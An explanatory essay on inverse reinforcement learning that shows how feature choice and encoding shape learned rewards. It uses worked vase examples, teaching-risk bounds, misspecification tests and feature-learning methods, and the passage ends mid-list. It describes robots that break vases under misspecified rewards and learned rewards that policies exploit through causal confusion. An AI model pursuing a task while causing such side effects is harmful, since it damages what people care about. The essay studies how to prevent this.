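# How the choice and encoding of features affect the rewards recovered by inverse reinforcement learning

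## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects a high total reward under a given function. IRL takes the behaviour of a person, an animal or a machine as input and returns a reward function under which that behaviour makes sense. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

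The main attraction of IRL is that people can often do a task well without being able to specify what doing it well means. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving. Both could drive competently, but neither trusted himself to write a reward function that correctly balanced speed, following distance, lane changes and everything else. Engineers in that position usually adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. With IRL, they can record a good driver and infer the reward from the recording. Economists study nearly the same problem as dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million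 trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

In many IRL methods, a designer first chooses a list of features, which are numbers computed from the situation (such as the distance travelled or the count of broken objects). The algorithm then fits one weight to each feature, so it searches only the reward functions that those features can express. The result depends on which features the designer chooses, how the designer encodes them, and whether the demonstrations contain any evidence about them. A feature that matters a great deal to the demonstrator can still get a weight near zero, and if that feature measures a harm, the learned reward barely penalises it.

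### Linear rewards and feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting step by step. At each step the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position and the condition of the furniture. The agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states visited and actions taken in one run. In the basic IRL problem, the learner is given the whole process except the reward, along with a set of trajectories from a demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour serves as evidence.

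Abbeel and Ng assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of k known features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s and w is the list of weights. In the driving case, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car, and a second might record whether the car is in the middle lane. The designer supplies φ and the algorithm has to find w.

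The linear form has a very convenient consequence. The value of a policy π is the total reward that it earns on average, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Since the weights are the same at every step and in every run, they can come out of the average:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the total of each feature along a trajectory, averaged over the trajectories the policy produces. A policy's value depends on its behaviour only through μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every w, including the demonstrator's. Suppose, leaving discounting aside, that one policy always takes a five-step path while another alternates between four steps and six, and that each breaks a vase on one trip in ten. With a weight of −0.5 per step and −3 per broken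 vase, both are worth −2.8. If the weight per broken vase is +3 instead, both are worth −2.2.

This means a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without finding out what the demonstrator wants. It only has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, which it can estimate by averaging over the recorded trajectories. An approximate match is also enough. If the two vectors are within ε of each other, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds such a match in rounds. Each round, it looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when the margin falls to ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's.

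Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the final weights need not be the true ones, which does not matter for their purpose. But feature expectations depend on both the policy and the environment. Once the robot moves to a room with a different layout, the demonstrator's averages from the old room are no longer a sensible target, and the robot has to plan with the weights. Such transfer is one of the standard reasons for learning a reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while a reward function carries over. This is a good argument if the recovered reward is right, but matching feature expectations in the old room does not establish that it is.

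### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

For any observed policy, many reward functions make it optimal, a difficulty Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The simplest is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged. Rawat and Rust describe a less obvious family of rewards, which differ by terms that cancel out along a trajectory. These rewards all produce the same behaviour in one environment but can produce different behaviour if the transition probabilities change. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces the problem as "inherently ill-posed". The weights, or combinations of weights, that enough demonstrations could identify depend on the environments in which the demonstrator acts.

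Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This works less well when the demonstrator makes mistakes, because there may then be no reward, other than a degenerate one, that makes the recorded behaviour optimal.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach, which treats behaviour as random from the start. Many probability distributions over trajectories have the same average feature totals as the demonstrations. Among these they choose the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that spreads its probability most evenly and so adds no preference beyond what the match requires. When the environment has no randomness of its own, the result is

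P(ξ | w) = exp(w·φ(ξ)) / Z(w)

where ξ is a trajectory, φ(ξ) is the total of each feature along it, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. One can read the formula as a model of a demonstrator who usually chooses well, slips now and then, and rarely makes an expensive mistake.

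The all-zero reward no longer explains all behaviour equally well here, because it implies that all trajectories are equally likely, and a demonstrator who favours short routes is evidence against that. The scale of the weights also becomes meaningful, since larger weights imply a more consistent demonstrator.

To fit the weights, one maximises the probability of the demonstrations. The logarithm of the probability of a single trajectory is w·φ(ξ) − log Z(w). Differentiating the first term with respect to w gives φ(ξ), the feature totals that the demonstrator produced. Differentiating log Z(w) gives each trajectory's feature totals weighted by the trajectory's probability, which is the model's own feature expectation. Averaged over the demonstrations, then,

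gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The fitting procedure raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of that feature than the current weights predict, and lowers it when they contain less. When the demonstrated and predicted counts agree for every feature, the gradient is zero and fitting stops. This is the same matching condition that Abbeel and Ng use, reached by a different method. For a linear reward the problem is convex, so gradient steps cannot get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global.

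Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely path shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the path the driver took. A maximum margin method reached 75.3 percent, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4 percent. These scores measure how well the model predicts routes in the city where the demonstrations were recorded. They are weaker evidence about any single weight, because a badly wrong weight could barely reduce accuracy if its feature hardly varied among the sensible routes.

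This formulation is still a standard starting point. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) restates its probability model and gradient. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the linear version, then replaces the weighted sum with a distance between features and parameters.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change that an agent causes and that its task did not require. Some side effects are welcome or neutral, but the ones at issue here are harmful. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. A reward function that leaves something out gives it no weight, so an agent that maximises the function will accept major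 damage to it for a tiny advantage on the task.

A designer who thinks of the vase can easily add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer could list and penalise every such disruption. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gives a factory example, in which rewarding an agent for making a widget may be easy but penalising all the bad things it might do along the way is hard.

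In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) add that people forget these preferences, even when a list would have been short, because the preferences are already satisfied. Someone who asks a robot to go to the door is standing in a room full of unbroken vases, and nothing prompts them to think about the vases. Shah and colleagues connect this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. A description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes, and far more stays the same.

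On the face of it, IRL is a good way to avoid forgetting things when specifying a reward. Nobody has to remember to mention a vase, because a person who cares about it will walk around it, and the data will include that detour. But this only works if the person had some reason to walk near the vase.

### The vase example

Suppose a person crosses a room to reach a door. There are three routes, of 4, 6 and 10 steps, and taking one of them breaks a vase. The reward has two features, the number of steps and the number of broken vases. Each step has a weight of −0.5. The person's true weight on a broken vase is −3, so they would walk up to six extra steps to avoid breaking it. The second feature counts a broken vase once, when it breaks, so its weight equals the penalty per harm, which is the change in total reward when the harm happens once.

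The room comes in two layouts. In the far room the vase stands on the 10-step route, and in the near room it stands on the 4-step route. The true weights give these totals:

| Route | Reward from steps alone | Total in the far room | Total in the near room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 steps | −2 | −2 | −5 (vase breaks) |
| 6 steps | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 10 steps | −5 | −8 (vase breaks) | −5 |

The best route in the far room is the short one, and in the near room it is the 6-step detour.

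Now suppose the person makes ten trips in the far room without breaking the vase, and a learner fits the vase weight b by maximum entropy IRL. The learner holds the step weight fixed at its correct value of −0.5, so b is the only unknown. Its prior, which describes how plausible each value of b is before any data, is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

For a given b, the 10-step route in the far room has total reward b − 5, so the model's probability that a trip breaks the vase is

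p(b) = e^(b−5) / (e^−2 + e^−3 + e^(b−5))

This is also the expected number of broken vases per trip. The observed number is zero on all ten trips, so observed minus expected, summed over the trips, is −10p(b). (The room has no randomness, and Shah and colleagues show that in this case the gradient takes the observed-minus-expected form even for a single trajectory.) How the ten trips divide between the 4-step and 6-step routes makes no difference to b. The logarithm of the prior is −b²/2 plus a constant, which contributes −b to the gradient. At the most probable weight the two contributions add up to zero:

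−10p(b) − b = 0, or b = −10p(b)

The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but it can be solved quickly by trying values of b. At b = 0, p(b) is about 0.035, so the right-hand side is −0.35, which is lower than b. At b = −0.27, p(b) is 0.027, so the right-hand side is −0.27, which matches b. The learned vase weight is therefore about −0.27, less than a tenth the size of the true weight of −3.

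The prior strongly affects this result. Without it, the gradient would be −10p(b), which is negative for every b, so the weight would fall without limit during fitting. But the data are only very weak evidence for a strong penalty. A person who did not care about vases would complete ten trips without breaking one about 70 percent of the time, because the 10-step route is so long, compared with about 98 percent for a person with the true weight of −3. Moving b from 0 to −3 raises the log-probability of the demonstrations by only 0.34, but lowers the log of the prior by 4.5.

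None of this affects the robot's behaviour in the far room. A robot that plans with the learned weights takes the 4-step route there and leaves the vase intact, as it would with any vase weight of zero or below. In the near room, the same robot takes the 4-step route and breaks the vase, because the learned weights give that route a reward of −2.27 (−2 for the steps and −0.27 for the vase) and the 6-step route around the vase a reward of −3. Under the person's own weights, the 4-step route has a reward of −5, which is worse than the −3 for the 6-step route.

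Shah and colleagues found the same failure in a gridworld in 2019. Their robot sees the state of a room after a person, Alice, has been acting in it, but no demonstrations. The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, uses the ways Alice could have arrived at that state to infer weights on hand-written features, including the number of broken vases. The designer's instruction rewards only reaching a purple door. When the vase stood in the middle of the room, where Alice could easily have broken it, the algorithm inferred a negative weight on broken vases and the robot went around. In a second room, the vase stood directly on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would reasonably have taken. The inferred weight was close to zero, and the robot broke the vase.

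That result holds when the algorithm is given Alice's starting position. Shah and colleagues also ran it with every starting position equally likely. The algorithm then had to account for the possibility that Alice set out from the purple door, with the vase on her shortest path, and this time the robot avoided the vase.

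## Choosing which features to include, and noticing that one is missing

In the vase example, the learner's features included the number of broken vases, but the weight on that feature came out too small because the person had no reason to go near the vase. A designer can also make mistakes earlier, when choosing the features. The list may omit a harm or merge it with something harmless. It may also include a harmless quantity that happens to vary with the harm, or too many irrelevant quantities for the learner to rule out from the demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same kind help only with the last of these problems.

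### Leaving out a harm

Suppose the learner's only feature is the number of steps, and the person makes ten trips in the near room, taking the 6-step detour every time. With a step weight of a, the maximum entropy model gives the three routes probabilities proportional to e^(4a), e^(6a) and e^(10a). Without a prior, fitting stops when the predicted average number of steps equals the observed average of 6:

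(4e^(4a) + 6e^(6a) + 10e^(10a)) / (e^(4a) + e^(6a) + e^(10a)) = 6

This simplifies to e^(6a) = 1/2, so a is about −0.12, whereas the true step weight is −0.5. The learner has no feature for the vase, so it attributes the person's detours to near-indifference to distance. The fitted model gives the 4-step route a probability of 44 percent, although the person never took it. A robot that plans with this reward takes that route and breaks the vase.

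In the far room the error goes the other way. If the person makes many trips there and follows the maximum entropy model with the true weights, the steps-only fit gives about −0.62 per step. The person avoids the 10-step route partly because of the vase, but the learner attributes all of that avoidance to the route's length.

An omitted feature can also distort the weight learned for an unrelated feature. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it farther from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also unintentionally changes the arm's height above the table, for which the robot does have a feature. The robot therefore learns to carry things closer to the table.

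### Merging two outcomes

Now suppose the learner does record the vase, but under a feature called "object touched", which also counts stepping on a carpet. The person's true weight is −3 for breaking a vase and 0 for stepping on a carpet. They make 100 trips in the near room and another 100 in a room of the same shape, with a carpet in place of the vase on the 4-step route. If they follow the maximum entropy model with these weights, they break the vase on about 11 of the first 100 trips and step on the carpet on about 71 of the second 100.

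Hold the step weight at −0.5 again, and let c be the weight on touching something. The odds of taking the 4-step route are then e^(c−2) to (e^−3 + e^−5). If q is the share of trips on which the person touches something, matching the predicted odds to the observed odds gives

c = ln(q / (1 − q)) − 0.873

With separate features, q = 0.11 gives a vase weight of −2.96 and q = 0.71 gives a carpet weight of 0.02, both very close to the true weights. Merging the features gives 82 touches in 200 trips, so q = 0.41 and the shared weight is −1.24. A robot with this weight detours around carpets needlessly and walks at most two extra steps to avoid a vase, while the person would walk up to six.

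The merged weight also depends on how often each outcome comes up. If the person makes 300 trips in the carpet room instead of 100, and nothing else changes, q rises to 0.56 and the weight shrinks to −0.63. A robot with that weight takes the 4-step route in the near room and breaks the vase.

Comparing the predicted and observed touches room by room reveals the problem. In the version with 100 trips per room, the fitted model predicts 41 touches in each room, while the person touched something 11 times in one and 71 times in the other. The total count does not reveal the problem, because the model predicts exactly as many touches as the learner observed.

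### Correlated and surplus features

Suppose that in every demonstration the vase stands on a small rug, and the learner has separate features for breaking the vase and for stepping on the rug. The two features then always have equal counts, so the demonstrations determine only the sum of their weights. If that sum is −3 and the prior treats the features alike, each gets −1.5. The robot then avoids rugs unnecessarily, and its penalty for breaking a vase on a bare floor is half what it should be. If the list includes the rug but not the vase, the rug gets the whole −3. The learned reward still reproduces every demonstration, but it has no penalty for breaking a vase on a bare floor, so the robot may break one.

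Irrelevant features cause a related problem. When there are many of them and only a few demonstrations, some will happen to distinguish what the demonstrator did from what they could have done instead, and the fitted reward will give those features weight.

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated highway with many distracting features. Their own algorithm, FIRL, selects and combines features. They compared it with maximum margin planning, which puts a weight on every feature supplied, and with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Each method learned from a "lawful" driver and then drove on a new stretch of road:

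| Policy | Actions mispredicted | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.05 |

The two methods without feature selection drove about as slowly as a random policy. Levine and colleagues also tried a boosted version of maximum margin planning that started with one relevant speed feature and could add others. Its average speed was 2.41, the same as the demonstrator's. But the videos showed it speeding in the right lane, and a version trained on an "outlaw" driver often sped near police cars. Both policies had lost a key element of the demonstrator's behaviour, which could not be detected from average speed.

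### Teaching risk

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, derived a bound on how much reward a learner can lose because its feature list is incomplete. The demonstrator's reward is w\*·φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1. The learner observes only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. A can drop a coordinate, so that the learner is missing a feature, or add two coordinates together, so that the learner observes only their sum.

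Suppose the learner finds a policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations perfectly, as far as it can see. Let d be the difference between the two policies' true feature expectations. A perfect match means that Ad = 0, so d lies in a direction that is invisible to the learner. The loss in true value is w\*·d. The teaching risk is the largest possible loss per unit of invisible difference:

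ρ(A; w\*) = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The loss is therefore at most ρ‖d‖. Here ρ is the length of the part of w\* that lies in the invisible directions. It ranges from 0, when the learner observes everything that affects the reward, to 1, when it observes none of it.

In the vase example, the weights of −0.5 per step and −3 per vase become −0.16 and −0.99 after scaling. The teaching risk is 0.99 for a learner without the vase feature and 0.16 for one without the step feature. Merging the vase feature with the harmless carpet feature gives a risk of 0.70, because the learner can't distinguish breaking a vase from crossing the carpet.

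The near room shows that the bound can be tight. The demonstrator always takes 6 steps and never breaks the vase. A steps-only learner can match the average of 6 by taking the 4-step route on two trips out of three and the 10-step route on the third. It then breaks a vase on two trips in three and loses 2 units of reward per trip under the person's original weights, which exactly equals the bound.

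For an approximate match, with ‖Ad‖ below ε, Haug and colleagues prove that

loss < ε / σ(A) + ρ(A; w\*) · D

Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to the invisible directions, and it equals 1 when A only drops features. To prove the bound, we split d into a visible part and an invisible part. The visible part is shorter than ε/σ(A), and since w\* has length 1, it contributes less than ε/σ(A) to the loss. The invisible part contributes at most ρ times its length, which is at most D. More demonstrations can reduce ε but do not change ρ.

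Such a learner can even do badly after a good demonstration. In one of their examples, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can recognise only the middle cell. The best policy is to go to the right end and stay there. Because the learner sees only how often the demonstrator visits the middle, it could match this demonstration by going to the left end, which is the worst possible policy. The learner's worst case improves if the demonstrator instead follows a worse policy, going to the middle and alternating between that cell and its right-hand neighbour.

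Haug and colleagues propose teaching features as well as behaviour. In each round, the teacher picks from a fixed set the feature that most reduces the teaching risk ρ, adds it to the learner's worldview, and lets the learner train again. If the choice were unrestricted, the teacher could give the learner w\* as a feature, which amounts to stating the reward. In gridworlds with 100 true features and 70 teachable ones, this greedy rule did much better than adding features at random, and almost as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate. The bound was pessimistic in these experiments, since learners with a fairly high teaching risk often performed well.

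Side effects are difficult to handle this way because the teacher needs to know w\*. Someone who has forgotten that they care about vases will not think to teach the vase feature. It would help if the robot could notice that a feature is missing.

### Detecting that no weighting fits

If the demonstrator cares about something the learner can't represent, the demonstrator's best behaviour may look like a mistake under every reward the learner can express. Haug and colleagues prove that this always happens when ρ is above 0, provided the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In the near room, with steps as the only feature, a negative weight makes the 4-step route best and a positive weight makes the 10-step route best, so no nonzero weight makes the 6-step route best.

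Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this idea into a test. They add a confidence parameter β to the maximum entropy model. Written in terms of rewards, it becomes

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(ξ))

where θ is a weight vector of length 1. The restriction on length is necessary because doubling θ and halving β would give the same probabilities. A high β means that the person acts almost optimally for θ, and β = 0 means that they act at random. The robot keeps a joint belief over θ and β and updates both with each demonstration. It raises a flag if, for every θ, the most probable β is below a chosen threshold. It can then stop and ask the person what they meant.

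The steps-only fits above show how this test would behave in the vase example. With a single feature, θ is +1 or −1, and β is the size of the step weight. The person's behaviour would give a β of 0.5 in a room with no vase. It gives 0.12 in the near room and 0.62 in the far room. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the near room but pass the far room, where the missing feature makes the demonstrator look more consistent than usual. So the test can find a missing harm only when the demonstrator has given something up to avoid it. The teaching risk is 0.99 in both rooms. The smoothness condition in Haug and colleagues' proof fails here because the three routes give a triangle, which has corners.

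Bobu and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a simulated demonstration that kept the cup close to the table, the robot assigned high probability to the correct weights and to a high β. A real person's noisier demonstration of the same motion still led it to the correct weights, with a somewhat lower β. When the demonstration instead kept the cup away from the person's body, for which the robot had no feature, its belief was spread across all weightings and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

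Their 2018 paper handles physical corrections, where the robot has to respond in real time and a full joint belief would be too slow. The robot looks at how a push changed its features and calculates the gentlest push that would have produced the same change. Its estimate of β is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u\* is the gentlest equivalent and k is the number of dimensions of the push. If someone wants the cup lower, they'll push more or less straight down, so u is close to u\* and β̂ is large. If they push sideways and the arm happens to drop a little, a much gentler downward push would have had the same effect on height. In that case β̂ is small, and the robot concludes that the person was probably not talking about height. It then scales its usual weight update by the probability that the correction concerned a feature it knows.

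To test this, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm in four tasks. When the corrections concerned a feature that the robot lacked, the method had significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the method. This is good evidence that the robot can avoid learning the wrong reward from such corrections, but it still doesn't learn what the person wanted, because a low β̂ only keeps its weights from changing.

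The main limitation acknowledged in the 2020 paper is that the robot can mistake the effect of a missing feature for noise. This happens when a person wants something the robot's features don't capture, but those features still explain the person's behaviour fairly well. The problem gets worse as the feature set becomes more expressive, because there are more ways to explain any single demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect that only much more, and more varied, human input would expose the missing feature.

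### Finding new features

Once a designer or a robot detects that the feature list is inadequate, there are several ways to extend it, which differ mainly in what someone has to supply.

FIRL, the highway algorithm, needs a collection of simple component features. According to Levine and colleagues, it builds logical conjunctions of the components relevant to the demonstrator's behaviour, such as being in the right lane *and* driving fast. It starts with no reward features. Arora and Doshi explain that it repeatedly updates a candidate reward and builds a minimal regression tree over the states, whose branches supply the conjunctions needed for consistency with the demonstrations.

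This could repair the merged feature in the carpet example if the components include "object touched" and "object is fragile", because their conjunction separates the vase from the carpet. No conjunction can separate the two objects if none of the components distinguishes them. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) also learned conjunctions and used them to predict taxi drivers' behaviour from GPS traces. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun) learned a nonlinear reward instead of a weighted sum, along with the relevance of each feature. Both methods still start with features that a designer has supplied.

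A person can also teach a feature directly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, introduced a kind of input called a feature trace. To teach "too close to the laptop", the person places the arm over the laptop and moves it steadily away. They don't have to put a number on any position. Every earlier state in the trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network φ learns to predict the order, with

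P(s above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

A second term in the training loss encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

When a correction fails the confidence test because its β̂ is below the threshold, the robot asks for traces, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and then uses the original correction to update that weight. This method was compared with deep IRL, which trains a neural network to produce the reward from the raw state, in three tasks with one missing feature each. The taught features gave a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, even though the deep network also had the known features as input and received more data points.

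Novices did less well. Twelve people, all with a technical background, taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to random ones. These features were good enough to beat deep IRL when only one feature was missing, but they had no reliable advantage when the robot had to build the whole reward from them. That second comparison was a hard test, because deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the physical robot. A bigger gap for side effects is that the experimenters told participants which feature to teach, and so did not test whether people can teach something they care about but have never put into words.

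Bobu and colleagues also expect that people would find it cumbersome to teach discontinuous features. The number of broken vases, for example, jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment of impact. Someone who moves the robot's arm steadily away from a vase is instead teaching distance from the vase, and a robot with that feature will keep away from vases it could safely pass.

Automatic selection requires less human work. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) generated candidate features as polynomials in the state variables and selected among them by correlation with the probability of trajectories. A follow-up by Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024), used products of up to three state variables as candidates. The method estimates the probability of each demonstrated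 trajectory from the density of states in the data. It then scores each candidate by how well its sum over a trajectory predicts that probability, keeps the best candidates, and fits their weights by maximum entropy IRL.

They tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, with 150 demonstrations for each. On a two-legged walker, policies trained on the selected features earned an average true reward of 3,108, compared with 1,233 for hand-picked features, 1,157 for the raw state variables, and 4,242 for the demonstrator. The gap was much smaller on the HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, where selected features earned 5,514 and hand-picked ones 4,991. Their rewards had 10 to 20 parameters, few enough for a person to read and edit, compared with 609 for the neural network rewards they tested against. For instance, doubling the coefficient of a forward-velocity term made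 the HalfCheetah run faster.

This selection rule works poorly for rarely seen harms, though. In the ten far-room trips, the number of broken vases is always zero. A quantity that never varies can't correlate with anything, so the rule would give no reason to keep it. The 2024 method also adds some deliberately poor trajectories and assigns them low probabilities, which could lead the rule to keep the vase feature if some of those trajectories broke vases. A designer who relies on automatic selection should check that the poor trajectories include broken vases.

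Language models can also suggest candidate features. Given a description of a room and a task, a model can easily list vases, cables and electrical sockets, including things the designer forgot. Someone still has to turn each name into a measurement, and a long list brings back the problem of surplus features. Putting a harm on the list also doesn't determine its weight, as the far room example showed.

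### Hand-chosen and learned features

Designers can combine hand-written and learned features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues kept four hand-written driving features (staying in lane, speed, heading and collision avoidance) and added one learned by a neural network. For training and validation, fifteen drivers each chose one trajectory from each of 100 simulated pairs. On a separate set of 75 pairs, adding the learned feature improved predictions of the drivers' choices by 2 to 21 percent for all but one driver, whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. Adding more learned features brought no significant further improvement.

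These results show that the hand-written feature list was missing something for most drivers. They are weaker evidence that the new feature measures what those drivers care about. Every test trajectory was optimal for some weighting of the hand-written features, so the tests covered only some of the ways a car could drive. A planner that maximises the new reward may find trajectories quite unlike the ones tested.

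The central worry about learned features is causal confusion, in which a reward model can learn to reward something that accompanies good behaviour in its training data, such as the rug under the vase, instead of the reason the behaviour is good. Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), training rewards on comparisons between trajectories in several simulated tasks. Some of these rewards had very low error on held-out comparisons but still produced poor policies, because optimising them drove the policy into states unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low. Irrelevant input features, noisy comparisons and missing information about the state all made the problem worse.

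Bobu and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with single features in their experiments on feature teaching. They found it surprisingly hard to train on the arm's positions and orientations together, because of spurious correlations between them, so they gave the network only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. A person who knew what the feature was about therefore had to choose the inputs. Baimukashev and colleagues likewise warn that matching every candidate feature can pick up correlations that exist only in a finite set of demonstrations, which is one reason they select only a few features.

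A hand-written feature, such as a count of broken vases, means the same thing in every room, but it covers only what the designer thought of. For ordinary aspects of a task, such as driving style, learning extra features seems well worth the risk, because demonstrations and comparisons contain plenty of examples and a bad feature will often show up as bad driving. But a careful demonstrator rarely causes harmful side effects, so a network has few or no examples of broken vases to learn from. When a designer can name the harm, I expect writing the feature by hand to be safer, with learned features added alongside it.

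## Writing a side effect as a feature or as a constraint

A designer who writes a vase feature by hand still has to choose what it records. It could record a state (the vase is broken), an event (the vase breaks now), a change from what would have happened without the robot, or a loss of options. The designer could also forbid the outcome instead of giving it a weight. The same demonstrations can lead to quite different behaviour depending on this choice.

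### States and events

Abbeel and Ng's features depend only on the current state, so the most direct way to encode the harm is with a feature that equals 1 in every state where the vase is broken. The reward then penalizes the broken vase at every step until the trip ends, so breaking it early incurs a larger total penalty than breaking it late. An event feature, which equals 1 only on the step when the vase breaks, applies the penalty once.

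Suppose the vase in the near room stands at the start of the 4-step route, so that anyone who breaks it spends all four steps with a broken vase. The person's penalty per harm is −3. Given enough demonstrations, IRL with the state feature learns a weight of −0.75 per step, which adds up to −3 over the four steps. In a second room, where the vase stands at the end of the 4-step route, the penalty for breaking it is then only −0.75. The route's total reward is −2.75, so the robot takes it instead of the 6-step detour, which totals −3. If the weight were learned in the second room and used in the first, the penalty would be −12 instead of −3, and the robot would walk up to 24 extra steps to avoid breaking the vase. With the event feature, the weight is −3 in both rooms.

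The discrepancy arises because trips end. If the process went on forever with discount factor γ, a vase broken at time t would add a total penalty of γᵗ/(1−γ) times the state weight, so the state form would be equivalent to the event form with a larger weight.

A second drawback of state features is that they penalize the robot even if the vase was already broken when it arrived. A weight of −0.75 then lowers the reward for every step from −0.5 to −1.25, so the robot hurries needlessly. However, the state feature's penalty stops once someone mends the vase, while the event feature gives no credit for repairs.

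Some harms aren't recorded in the state, so the features that represent them have to depend on the action as well. The blog post *Goal completion* describes a rocket whose state consists of its position and velocity. Accelerating by 2 makes some passengers uncomfortable and carries a penalty of 10, while accelerating by 3 kills some of them and carries a penalty of 1,000. The expert pilot never accelerates by more than 1, so IRL can learn to avoid both harms but can't learn that killing passengers is a hundred times worse than making them uncomfortable.

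### Who caused the harm

Suppose a cat breaks the vase on one trip and the robot breaks it on another, and the state records only everyone's position and the vase's condition. Once the vase is broken and everyone's position is the same on both trips, the states are identical, so any function of the current state assigns them the same penalty. To treat the trips differently, the designer can add a flag to the state that switches on when the robot's action breaks the vase. An event feature computed from the robot's action would also work if the vase breaks immediately, but not if the robot puts the vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off two steps later.

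Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, count a change as a side effect only if the plan causes it. Checking this requires comparing the actual state with a baseline, the state that would have come about without the plan. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the baseline as a function of the starting state, the previous state and the time. An agent therefore needs some of this information in addition to the current state, and usually a model that predicts what would happen if it did nothing.

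Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small gridworlds:

- The starting state. This penalises any change, including changes made by others. In a sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.
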